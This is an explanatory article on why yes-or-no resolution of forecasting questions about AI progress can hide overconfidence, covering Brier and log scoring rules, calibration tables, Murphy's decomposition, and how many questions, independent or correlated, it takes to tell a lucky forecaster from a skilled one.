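# Why yes-or-no resolution can hide overconfidence in forecasts about AI

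## What does a yes-or-no question record, and what does it leave out?

A forecasting question is a question about the future with rules, set in advance, for deciding the answer. On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people compete to answer these questions accurately, and on prediction markets such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out on the result. Many of the questions concern AI, such as whether a model will reach some score on a test by December, or whether a company will release its next system by the autumn. A question that can resolve only yes or no is called a binary question. Forecasters can answer it with a single probability, and the same method works for elections, laws and product launches. One worry is that a forecaster who was far too sure of a number may still score nearly full marks because the number happened to fall on the right side of the question's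 threshold.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) define a binary question as a statement, a resolution rule that names the source of the answer, and an outcome that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. One of their questions, dated 1 July 2026, was whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the first published figure for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the estimate on 13 August. The forecaster, in their case an AI system that can search for evidence, gives a probability that the answer will be yes.

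Most of the work in writing a yes-or-no question is specifying how its answer will be decided. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define their terms, use regularly published data where they can, and plan for the case where the source stops publishing. Only the site's administrators decide the resolution, meaning the official answer. A question should also pass the clairvoyance test, which the guidelines credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question definitively. Whether an AI will show a goal that its creators did not supply is a poor question by this standard, because there is no settled way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus advises authors to replace such questions with several specific ones, which often ask whether a number will cross a threshold.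 For the decline of the United States as a world power, its suggestions include whether American public debt will rise above 200% of GDP.

### Numbers cut at a threshold

In the British example, the growth rate is the underlying quantity and 0.6% is the threshold, the value at which the answer changes from no to yes. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, writes the outcome as a step function that equals 1 if the quantity is at or above a threshold K and 0 otherwise.

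Question writers turn numbers into yes-or-no questions in bulk. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an ongoing test of how well language models forecast. Of the 6,435 standard questions in its bank, 4,375 came from data series. A template turned each series into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench now releases 500 new questions every two weeks, half of them from datasets. For the dataset questions, the threshold is typically the value on the day of the forecast, sometimes multiplied by a factor, and the forecaster gives a probability for each of eight later dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

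Questions about dates work the same way. Wang and colleagues took a question from Polymarket on whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. The underlying quantity is the release date, and the threshold is the deadline.

A yes-or-no resolution doesn't record the margin, which is the distance between the outcome and the threshold. For example, Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*, a prediction market listing, required a leading model to score at least 90% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The answer was no by 49.3 points, but a best score of 89.9% would also have produced a no. This kind of question has two thresholds, a score and a date. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on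 FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* keeps the 90% threshold and extends the deadline by a year.

Taleb's objection to binary forecasts concerns the consequences of events. If the harm from an event grows with its size, the expected harm above a threshold K depends on how far above K the quantity may go, and multiplying K by the probability of crossing it gives only an approximation. For thin-tailed quantities, where extreme values are very rare, the approximation becomes accurate as K grows. For fat-tailed ones, the true figure approaches α/(α − 1) times the approximation, where α measures how quickly extreme values thin out. At α = 1.5, the approximation gives only a third of the expected harm. Taleb concludes that a good binary forecaster need not perform well when the size of the outcome matters, though he grants that binary forecasts are less exposed to errors in the forecaster's model.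 His argument is a reason to be careful in using binary forecasts. Whether a record of yes-or-no outcomes can reveal that a forecaster is overconfident is a separate question, which arises even for a benchmark score capped at 100%.

Some yes-or-no questions have no underlying number to recover. Taleb lists referendums and a single patient's survival among the real binaries, and Karger and colleagues point out that many of the most important questions, such as the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, lack a well-defined data series.

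### From a probability to a score

Both Karger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y:

(p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

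Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In Taleb's example, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on 30% of those occasions. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability, comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. If the forecasts in the top bin average 95% and only 80% of the events happen, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report this figure beside the Brier score because a forecaster who is good at separating events that will happen from those that won't can earn a good Brier score and still be overconfident.

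Neither measure is very useful for a single question. A forecast of 99% followed by a yes could reflect deep knowledge or unfounded confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* likewise tells competitors that scores on individual questions are not very informative and that only totals over many questions are of interest.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz answers right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually detect overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% confident contains some number, such as the length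 of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Moore and Healy's main criticism of earlier research applies directly to binary questions. Most studies of overestimation asked people a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asked how likely they were to be right. People were too sure. But Moore and Healy argue that overestimation and overprecision are the same thing in this design, because being too sure of an answer means both overrating one's own performance and being too certain. To separate them, a researcher needs a setting where someone can be too sure of having done badly. That isn't possible with two options, because being too sure that one is wrong means being too sure that the other is right.

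For forecasts about AI, overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most. A person forecasting a benchmark score is spreading belief over possible scores, not judging their own performance or their rank in a class. Moore and Healy define overprecision as a distribution that is narrower than reality warrants. Forecasters who expect fast progress and those who expect a standstill can be equally overprecise. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, describe the error as putting too much probability near a favoured answer. In their experiments, people knew their knowledge was incomplete but did not widen their distributions enough to allow for it.

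It is less clear whether people who are overprecise about one subject are overprecise about others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found substantial evidence of a stable trait across all three kinds of overconfidence. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested people across subjects, times and measures and judged the evidence mixed. If Li and colleagues are right, a forecaster who is overprecise about benchmark scores may not be overprecise about release dates, so a reader of forecasting records can't confidently infer one from the other.

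### One benchmark, two forecasters

Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores are an example of how overprecision can go undetected by a binary question. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, scored by the share an AI system solves. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to forecast, among other things, the best score by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the median forecast as 88% and the outcome as 80.9%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the organisers took the median of the respondents' own medians, so the 88% shows where people centred their forecasts but not how sure they were.

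Those two figures are real, and the rest of the example is invented. The survey asked for a number, but suppose it had asked a yes-or-no question, whether the best score would be above 80%. Suppose also that two forecasters have beliefs that follow a bell curve. The first expects 88%, like the real median respondent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which means a probability of about two-thirds that the score is between 85% and 91%. The second expects 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

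The first forecaster's distribution is centred 2.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the probability of a yes is about 99.6%. The second forecaster's is centred on the threshold, so the probability is 50%. The outcome was 80.9, so the question resolved yes.

| Invented forecaster | Belief about the score | Probability of "above 80%" | Brier score | Distance from 80.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
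| First | 88, standard deviation 3 | 99.6% | 0.00 | 7.1 points, or 2.4 standard deviations |
| Second | 80, standard deviation 10 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.9 points, or 0.1 standard deviations |

The first forecaster has a nearly perfect score, and the second scores no better than a coin toss. Yet the first forecaster's distribution gave a result of 80.9 or lower only about a 1 in 100 chance. A score on the whole distribution would put the second forecaster ahead. Expressing more uncertainty would even have worsened the first forecaster's score on the yes-or-no question. With the same centre of 88 but a standard deviation of 10, the probability falls to 79% and the Brier score rises to about 0.04.

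If the threshold were 81, the answer would be no, by a tenth of a point. The first forecaster's probability would still be 99%, for a Brier score of 0.98, and the second's would be 46%, for 0.21. The forecasters' beliefs and the actual result would be the same as before. The 0.9-point margin in the first forecaster's favor at the original threshold is also small compared with the effect of decisions about measurement. Binksmith and colleagues counted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, which excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model from the best of five attempts. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a change of test set-up in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly.

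The example does not prove that the second forecaster was better, because a single result would also tend to fall near the centre of a needlessly wide distribution. One bad miss doesn't show that someone is a poor forecaster either. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project overpredicted SWE-bench Verified, and it was his worst question relative to other people, but he still came tenth of 413.

Real forecasters also give narrow distributions. In February 2025 ten people gave distributions for the same quantity on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Their combined median was 94.2, with the middle half of the probability between 90.5 and 96.9. The outcome was almost ten points below that range. On the invented question, "above 80%?", the same ten people would have leaned heavily towards yes and looked accurate.

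### What the single probability conceals

A yes-or-no question records whether a result passed a threshold, but not by how much. A score that clears the threshold by 0.9 points and one that clears it by 15 both resolve as yes. Dividing the possible scores into ranges recovers some of this information. On the prediction site Manifold, a market also titled *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* used six ranges, but the one that contained the outcome ran from 75% to 85%, so it didn't distinguish 80.9% from 84.9% either.

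The second part is that a binary question can fail to show how wide the forecaster's distribution was. For a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of ending above a threshold K is

p = Φ((μ − K)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Centre and width enter only through one ratio. Somebody who expects 80 give or take 1 point and somebody who expects 80 give or take 10 both answer 50% to "above 80%?". A forecaster who expects 82 with a standard deviation of 0.75 gives the same 99.6% as the one who expects 88 with a standard deviation of 3. No scoring rule can tell such people apart on that question, because they have submitted the same number. A second threshold on the same quantity would separate them, and so would the method that Metaculus uses for numerical questions, where forecasters submit a whole distribution.

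The first part of the claim is true by construction, but the second is certain only for a single question. Over a long series, a forecaster who keeps saying 99% because their distributions are too narrow should see a growing number of questions resolve no. The dispute is about how many questions that takes and how heavily the score counts each one.

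## Do proper scoring rules punish overconfidence on yes-or-no questions?

Over enough questions, proper scoring rules give a forecaster who is too sure a worse score than one who states the true chance. How much worse depends on the rule, and on a single question the overconfident forecaster will often get the better score.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations, so he proposed the squared-error score that now bears his name in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Under an arbitrary scoring system, a forecaster may do better by studying the scoring than by studying the weather. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat this score by stating only 0% and 100%, without the skill to justify such certainty, "is fooling nobody but himself". His original version adds the squared errors for both possible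 outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the version now common for binary questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general property that makes a scoring rule proper.

### Why the true chance gets the best expected score

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs.

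The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the probability that a forecaster states and p the true chance of a yes. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast, so even a forecaster who knew the true chance, p, could not avoid it. The other term, (q − p)², is the expected penalty for stating q instead of p, and it is zero only when q equals p.

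The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q after a yes and ln(1 − q) after a no. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the log score is strictly proper too. The expected penalty for stating q is

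p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### A 70% chance and a 90% forecast

Suppose the true chance of a yes is 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%.

| | If yes | If no | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 70% forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 90% forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Effect of saying 90% | gains 0.08 | loses 0.32 | loses 0.04 |
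| Log score of the 70% forecast | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Log score of the 90% forecast | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Effect of saying 90% | gains 0.25 | loses 1.10 | loses 0.15 |

The 90% forecaster gets a better Brier score than the 70% forecaster on the 70% of questions that resolve yes, but loses four times as much on each question that resolves no. Over ten typical questions, the 90% forecaster gains 0.56 on the seven that resolve yes and loses 0.96 on the three that resolve no. To come out ahead, the 90% forecaster needs more than 80% of the questions to resolve yes. The average penalty of 0.04 per question is small compared with these gains and losses, so it can take many questions to detect.

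The 90% forecaster may be sincere. Someone who believes in a 90% chance expects a Brier score of 0.09 and thinks no other answer would do better. Their actual average is 0.25, which is what they would get by saying 50% every time. So a proper rule removes the incentive to exaggerate on purpose, but it can't stop people from being overconfident by mistake and can only penalize them after the questions resolve.

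If the true chance of an event is 70%, forecasting 50% or 90% adds the same 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty, because both forecasts are off by 20 points. Under the log score, forecasting 50% adds only 0.08, about half as much as forecasting 90%.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

The Brier and log scores differ most when forecasters are nearly certain. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, gives the expected penalty for a small error as about half the squared error times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score the factor is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when the true chance is 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%. The exact penalties for some larger errors follow the same pattern.

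| True chance | Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.144 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.010 | 0.367 |

The Brier score gives a nine-point error the same expected penalty anywhere on the probability scale, while the log score's expected penalty is about nine times as large for forecasting 99% when the true probability is 90% as for forecasting 59% when it is 50%.

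Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference by considering people who use a forecast to choose between two actions. Each person has a break-even probability, above which it makes sense to act. A forecast of 90% when the true chance is 70% misleads only people whose break-even probabilities lie between those two figures. The Brier score weights every break-even probability c equally, while the log score weights it by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0% or 100%. The log score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, where someone may need to know whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

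Metaculus uses the log score, rescaled so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. In its example, a forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance expects 28 points for forecasting 80%, 21 for 90%, and −34 for 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the unscaled score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong, so the change raises the expected score only if such forecasts fail less than about once in 255 times. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which prevents scores of minus infinity.

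The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Someone who says 99% about events that have an 80% chance averages a Brier score of 0.196, which beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%, since lower is better. The order reverses under the log score that Metaculus uses, where higher is better and the first forecaster averages −34 and the second 0. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so the same record could look good there and bad on Metaculus.

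Researchers who train AI systems to forecast also have to choose a scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment that trained language models on yes-or-no questions taken from the news, using one of five strictly proper scores as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

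### How a calibration table exposes overconfidence

A forecaster's average Brier score mixes how much they know with how well their probabilities express it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His formula is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The calculation groups forecasts by stated probability, as Wang and colleagues do when they measure calibration. Reliability is the same average gap between forecasts and outcomes, except that each group's gap is squared before averaging. Despite the name, a lower figure is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall,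 averaged in the same way. It is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and it is unrelated to the official answer to a question, which is also called a resolution. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall share of events that happened, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

Take an invented forecaster who has answered 100 questions, half of which resolved yes, using only three probabilities.

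| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Share | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to Murphy's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.009 | 0.025 |

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which here is 0.018 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.218. That beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so the average score alone would suggest modest skill. The table shows that the forecaster is also overconfident, because events they called 90% likely happened 75% of the time and events they called 10% likely happened 25% of the time.

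Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with how often those events actually happened. If the forecaster had said 25% and 75% instead of 10% and 90%, the score would have improved by exactly 0.018, to 0.200. Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. Exaggeration can't improve resolution either. Saying 1% and 99% would have left it at 0.05 and worsened reliability to 0.046.

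A gap in a calibration table can come from a bias towards one answer rather than from overconfidence. When a forecaster is overconfident, events they call likely happen less often than forecast, and events they call unlikely happen more often than forecast. Brier's 1950 paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts with a different pattern. It rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher, and only 10% of the time when the forecast was between 20% and 39%. The forecasts leaned towards rain over most of the scale.

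Each group also needs to contain enough forecasts. Siegert warns of problems when there are nearly as many groups as forecasts. If every forecast has its own group, the share of events that happened in each group is always 0% or 100%, so the reliability term equals the entire Brier score, whatever the forecaster's skill.

### What a good calibration table can't certify

A forecaster can have a perfect calibration table on yes-or-no questions and still be badly wrong about the underlying quantities. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) explains that calibration has one meaning for yes-or-no outcomes but several for quantities, some more demanding than others. One of these, threshold calibration, requires the stated probabilities to match the frequencies at every possible threshold, while a set of yes-or-no questions tests only the thresholds that someone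 chose to ask about.

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on many benchmarks. Each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the forecaster knows the centre of each curve but thinks the standard deviation is 2. If every question asks whether the score will be above the centre, the forecaster says 50% each time, and half the questions resolve yes. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the expected penalty for overconfidence is zero under any proper rule. If the questions had instead asked whether the score would be more than 10 points above the centre, the forecaster would have given a chance of less than one in a million to something that happens 16% of the time.

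ForecastBench's data questions, which typically set the threshold at the current value, resemble the first kind. If a series is as likely to rise as to fall, 50% is the right answer however far it might move, so that answer doesn't reveal whether a forecaster wrongly expects it to barely move.

Even asking about every threshold may not be enough. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast for a quantity with three possible values, such as low, middle and high. The forecast has three equally frequent versions.

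| Version | Stated chances (low, middle, high) | True chances (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecasts for "will it be low?" are perfectly calibrated. When the forecast is 50%, the event happens 50% of the time. When the forecast is 25%, in versions B and C, the event happens 10% and 40% of the time, for an average of 25%. The forecasts for "will it be high?" are also perfectly calibrated, so the tables for these two questions would show no sign of a problem. But the middle value comes up only 10% of the time when the forecast gives it a 25% chance, and 80% of the time when the forecast gives it a 50% chance.

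In a case study in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), statistically corrected rainfall forecasts looked calibrated on the usual check but gave too little probability to extreme amounts.

### Scores that reward exaggeration, or ignore it

The simplest way to score a probability is the linear rule, which gives the forecaster points equal to the probability they gave to what happened. This rule is improper. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with q whenever p is above 50%, so the best report is then 100%. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast earns 0.58 on average, a forecast of 90% earns 0.66 and a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. Metaculus gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average and a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. The absolute error, which is the distance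 between the forecast and the outcome, equals one minus the linear score and has the same flaw.

Counting correct calls has a different flaw. If any forecast above 50% counts as a yes, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all earn the same credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes accuracy of this kind as not proper. Gneiting and Raftery classify it more exactly as proper but not strictly proper, since an honest forecast does as well as any other, but many dishonest ones do equally well. Counting correct calls therefore doesn't reward exaggerating 70% to 99%, but it doesn't penalise it either. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI systems' forecasting, reports accuracy with a 50% cut-off alongside Brier and log scores, which do penalise exaggeration.

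When one outcome is rare, counting correct calls can make informative forecasts look worse than always predicting "no". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in particular districts in 1884. He was right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

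Finley could tell dangerous conditions from safe ones, though. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts but only 23 of the other 2,703. Treated as forecasts of 100% and 0%, his calls have a Brier score of 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for always saying no. If he had said 28% and 0.9% instead, the same calls would have scored 0.015, better than always saying no. The false certainty of his yes-or-no calls worsened his score by more than his skill improved it.

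Even a strictly proper score can encourage overconfidence when organisers turn it into a prize. MacKay explains that the reward has to be proportional to the score. If a weather forecaster gets a bonus for beating some target, or a tournament gives everything to the winner, forecasters can gain by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. MacKay's mathematics department at York ran prediction tournaments for football championships. After it switched to the log score, some players were certain of outcomes that didn't happen towards the end, and finished with minus infinity. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and describes this method as essentially proper if the tournament has enough independent questions. Questions about AI may not meet that condition, since a single model release can decide many of them.

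Deadlines can also create an incentive to overstate confidence. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. If a site averaged a forecaster's score only over the time until the question resolved, the forecaster could expect a better score by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. After an early yes, only the high forecasts would count. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero.

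## How long can a lucky overconfident forecaster stay ahead?

When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 90% scores worse than one who says 70% by an average of only 0.04 Brier points per question. Luck can hide a gap that small for dozens of questions, and for far longer if the outcomes share a cause.

The 90% forecaster gains 0.08 on each yes and loses 0.32 on each no. Over ten independent questions, they finish ahead only if nine or ten resolve yes, and the two forecasters tie if exactly eight do.

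| Yeses out of ten | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7¹⁰ | 2.8% |
| 9 | 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 | 12.1% |
| 8 | 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² | 23.3% |

The overconfident forecaster is therefore ahead about 15% of the time and tied about 23% of the time. The same calculation works for any number of questions.

| Independent questions | 90% forecaster ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% |
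| 20 | 11% | 13% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

A standard way to check whether a gap between two scores is more than luck is to compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an average. On one question, the gap between these forecasters takes one of two values 0.40 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.183. Over N questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.183/√N. The expected gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors after about 84 questions.

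Even 84 questions may not be enough to show which forecaster is better. At that point the expected gap is two standard errors, but the actual gap will be smaller than that about half the time. An 80% chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors takes about 170 questions. With the log score, the expected gap for this pair reaches two standard errors after about 65 questions instead of 84, because the log score penalizes misses more heavily.

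An observer who checks calibration can become suspicious much sooner. After 20 questions, the 90% forecaster will typically have seen 14 resolve yes. If 90% were the right probability, 14 or fewer would resolve yes only about 1% of the time. Showing that 90% is too high takes fewer questions than showing that 70% is better, because the 90% forecaster falls behind only when the share of yeses drops below 80%. The calibration check works well here because the forecaster gives the same probability every time. A real forecaster spreads 20 answers over many probabilities, which leaves only a few in each row of the calibration table.

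### Exposure to luck and penalty for error

MacKay gives a general formula for how much of a score is luck. Written so that lower scores are better, as with the Brier scores above, it is

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

where q is the forecast, p is the true chance, and X is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The first two terms are the unavoidable score and the expected penalty for error. MacKay calls the last term the exposure. It averages zero over many questions, but on any one question it can be much larger than the penalty. For a 90% forecast on a 70% event, the penalty is 0.04, while the exposure improves the score by 0.24 after a yes and worsens it by 0.56 after a no.

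A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so luck doesn't affect it. Luck matters more as forecasts move towards 0% or 100%, so the scores of bold forecasters vary more than those of cautious ones, whether or not the boldness is justified.

MacKay's main example compares a forecaster who is off by ten points with an imaginary "savant" who knows the true chances. If every true chance is 50%, the penalty for saying 40% or 60% is 0.01 per question, while the part of the score gap due to luck has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the penalty, so the worse forecaster beats the savant about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, that falls to about 2%.

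The same algebra gives a rule for any error. If one forecaster knows the true chance p and the other is off by d, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after

N = 16p(1 − p)/d²

questions. This gives 84 for the 70% and 90% forecasters and 400 for MacKay's example. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions, so a forecaster who says 55% about coin flips could go 1,600 questions before the expected gap was that large. Someone who says 99% when the true chance is 90% would need about 178 questions under the Brier score and about 99 under the log score.

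Real contests have no savant, so MacKay also shows how to compare two ordinary forecasters without knowing the true chances. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the gap between their average scores over N questions is at most about δ/√N. For forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap over 100 questions needs to be larger than 0.02 to be convincing.

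MacKay applied this test to his own victory in his department's 2010 World Cup tournament, in which players gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each of 64 matches. His average score was 0.298, against 0.333 for a player who gave every outcome the same chance. He beat the runner-up, who had simply converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities, by 0.002. He thinks a margin ten times larger would make the winner almost certainly the best forecaster. He concluded that he had probably been lucky, and that the leading players could be ranked only to within three to five places either way.

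### Questions that share a cause

All these figures apply only to independent questions, and many questions about AI are related. Scores on different benchmarks, the release dates of new models and the amount of work that AI systems can do all depend on the pace of AI progress. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be fast may answer 90% on ten questions about these things. Those ten forecasts are closer to one bet than ten, because most of them will be right if progress is fast and most will be wrong if it is slow.

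Statisticians measure how strongly two results move together with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for results that always match. If every pair of questions has correlation r, the chance variation in the average score is as large as it would be with

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions count as fewer than two. Reaching the equivalent of 84 independent questions is impossible unless r is below about 0.012, and at 0.01 it takes about 520 questions.

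The next table applies this to the 70% and 90% forecasters. In it, a shared cause raises or lowers the chance of a yes on all ten questions together, while the average chance stays at 70%. The correlations are illustrative and were not measured from real AI questions.

| Correlation | Ten questions count as | 90% forecaster ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 26% | 19% |
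| 0.5 | 1.8 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0% |

If all ten questions resolve the same way, the overconfident forecaster leads 70% of the time, just as after one question. The 90% forecaster is 0.8 ahead after ten yeses and 3.2 behind after ten noes, so correlation leaves the expected loss over ten questions at 0.4. But the forecaster will win most groups of ten questions by a small margin, and the large loss that reveals the error will come less often.

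Rewording half the questions to ask whether a score will stay below a threshold, instead of rising above it, would not solve the problem. A forecaster who said 90% to the original questions would say 10% to the reworded ones and get the same Brier scores. The forecaster's errors need to be independent from question to question, and they won't be if every answer comes from one belief about the pace of progress.

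*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern about tests of AI forecasters. In one set of test questions, many answers depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a system could bet on one candidate and answer the other questions to match. It is unclear whether current systems do this, partly because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. The paper recommends testing forecasters on several separate periods, since a larger set of questions from one period may still depend on the same few events. For forecasts about AI, that would mean testing forecasters in years of both fast and slow progress.

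Better contest rules can't remove this limit either. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers the extreme case in which every question is a copy of the first. Later answers then add no information, so no method of choosing a winner can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions there are.

### Why the winner may not be among the best

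Luck matters more when there are many contestants, because at least one of them is likely to be lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) showed with a simulation that this effect is stronger than it might seem. The simulation had 100 yes-or-no questions with true chances from 5% to 95%, and 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. On each question, a contestant with a typical error of ten points gave a forecast that was ten points too high or too low, at random.

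The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant. The most accurate contestants never won.

Skill matters much more in a contest between two people. Aldous and Bruss (2020) report in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* that a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points has about a 75% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20 points over 100 questions. If the gap in typical error is 10 points, the chance is about 92%.

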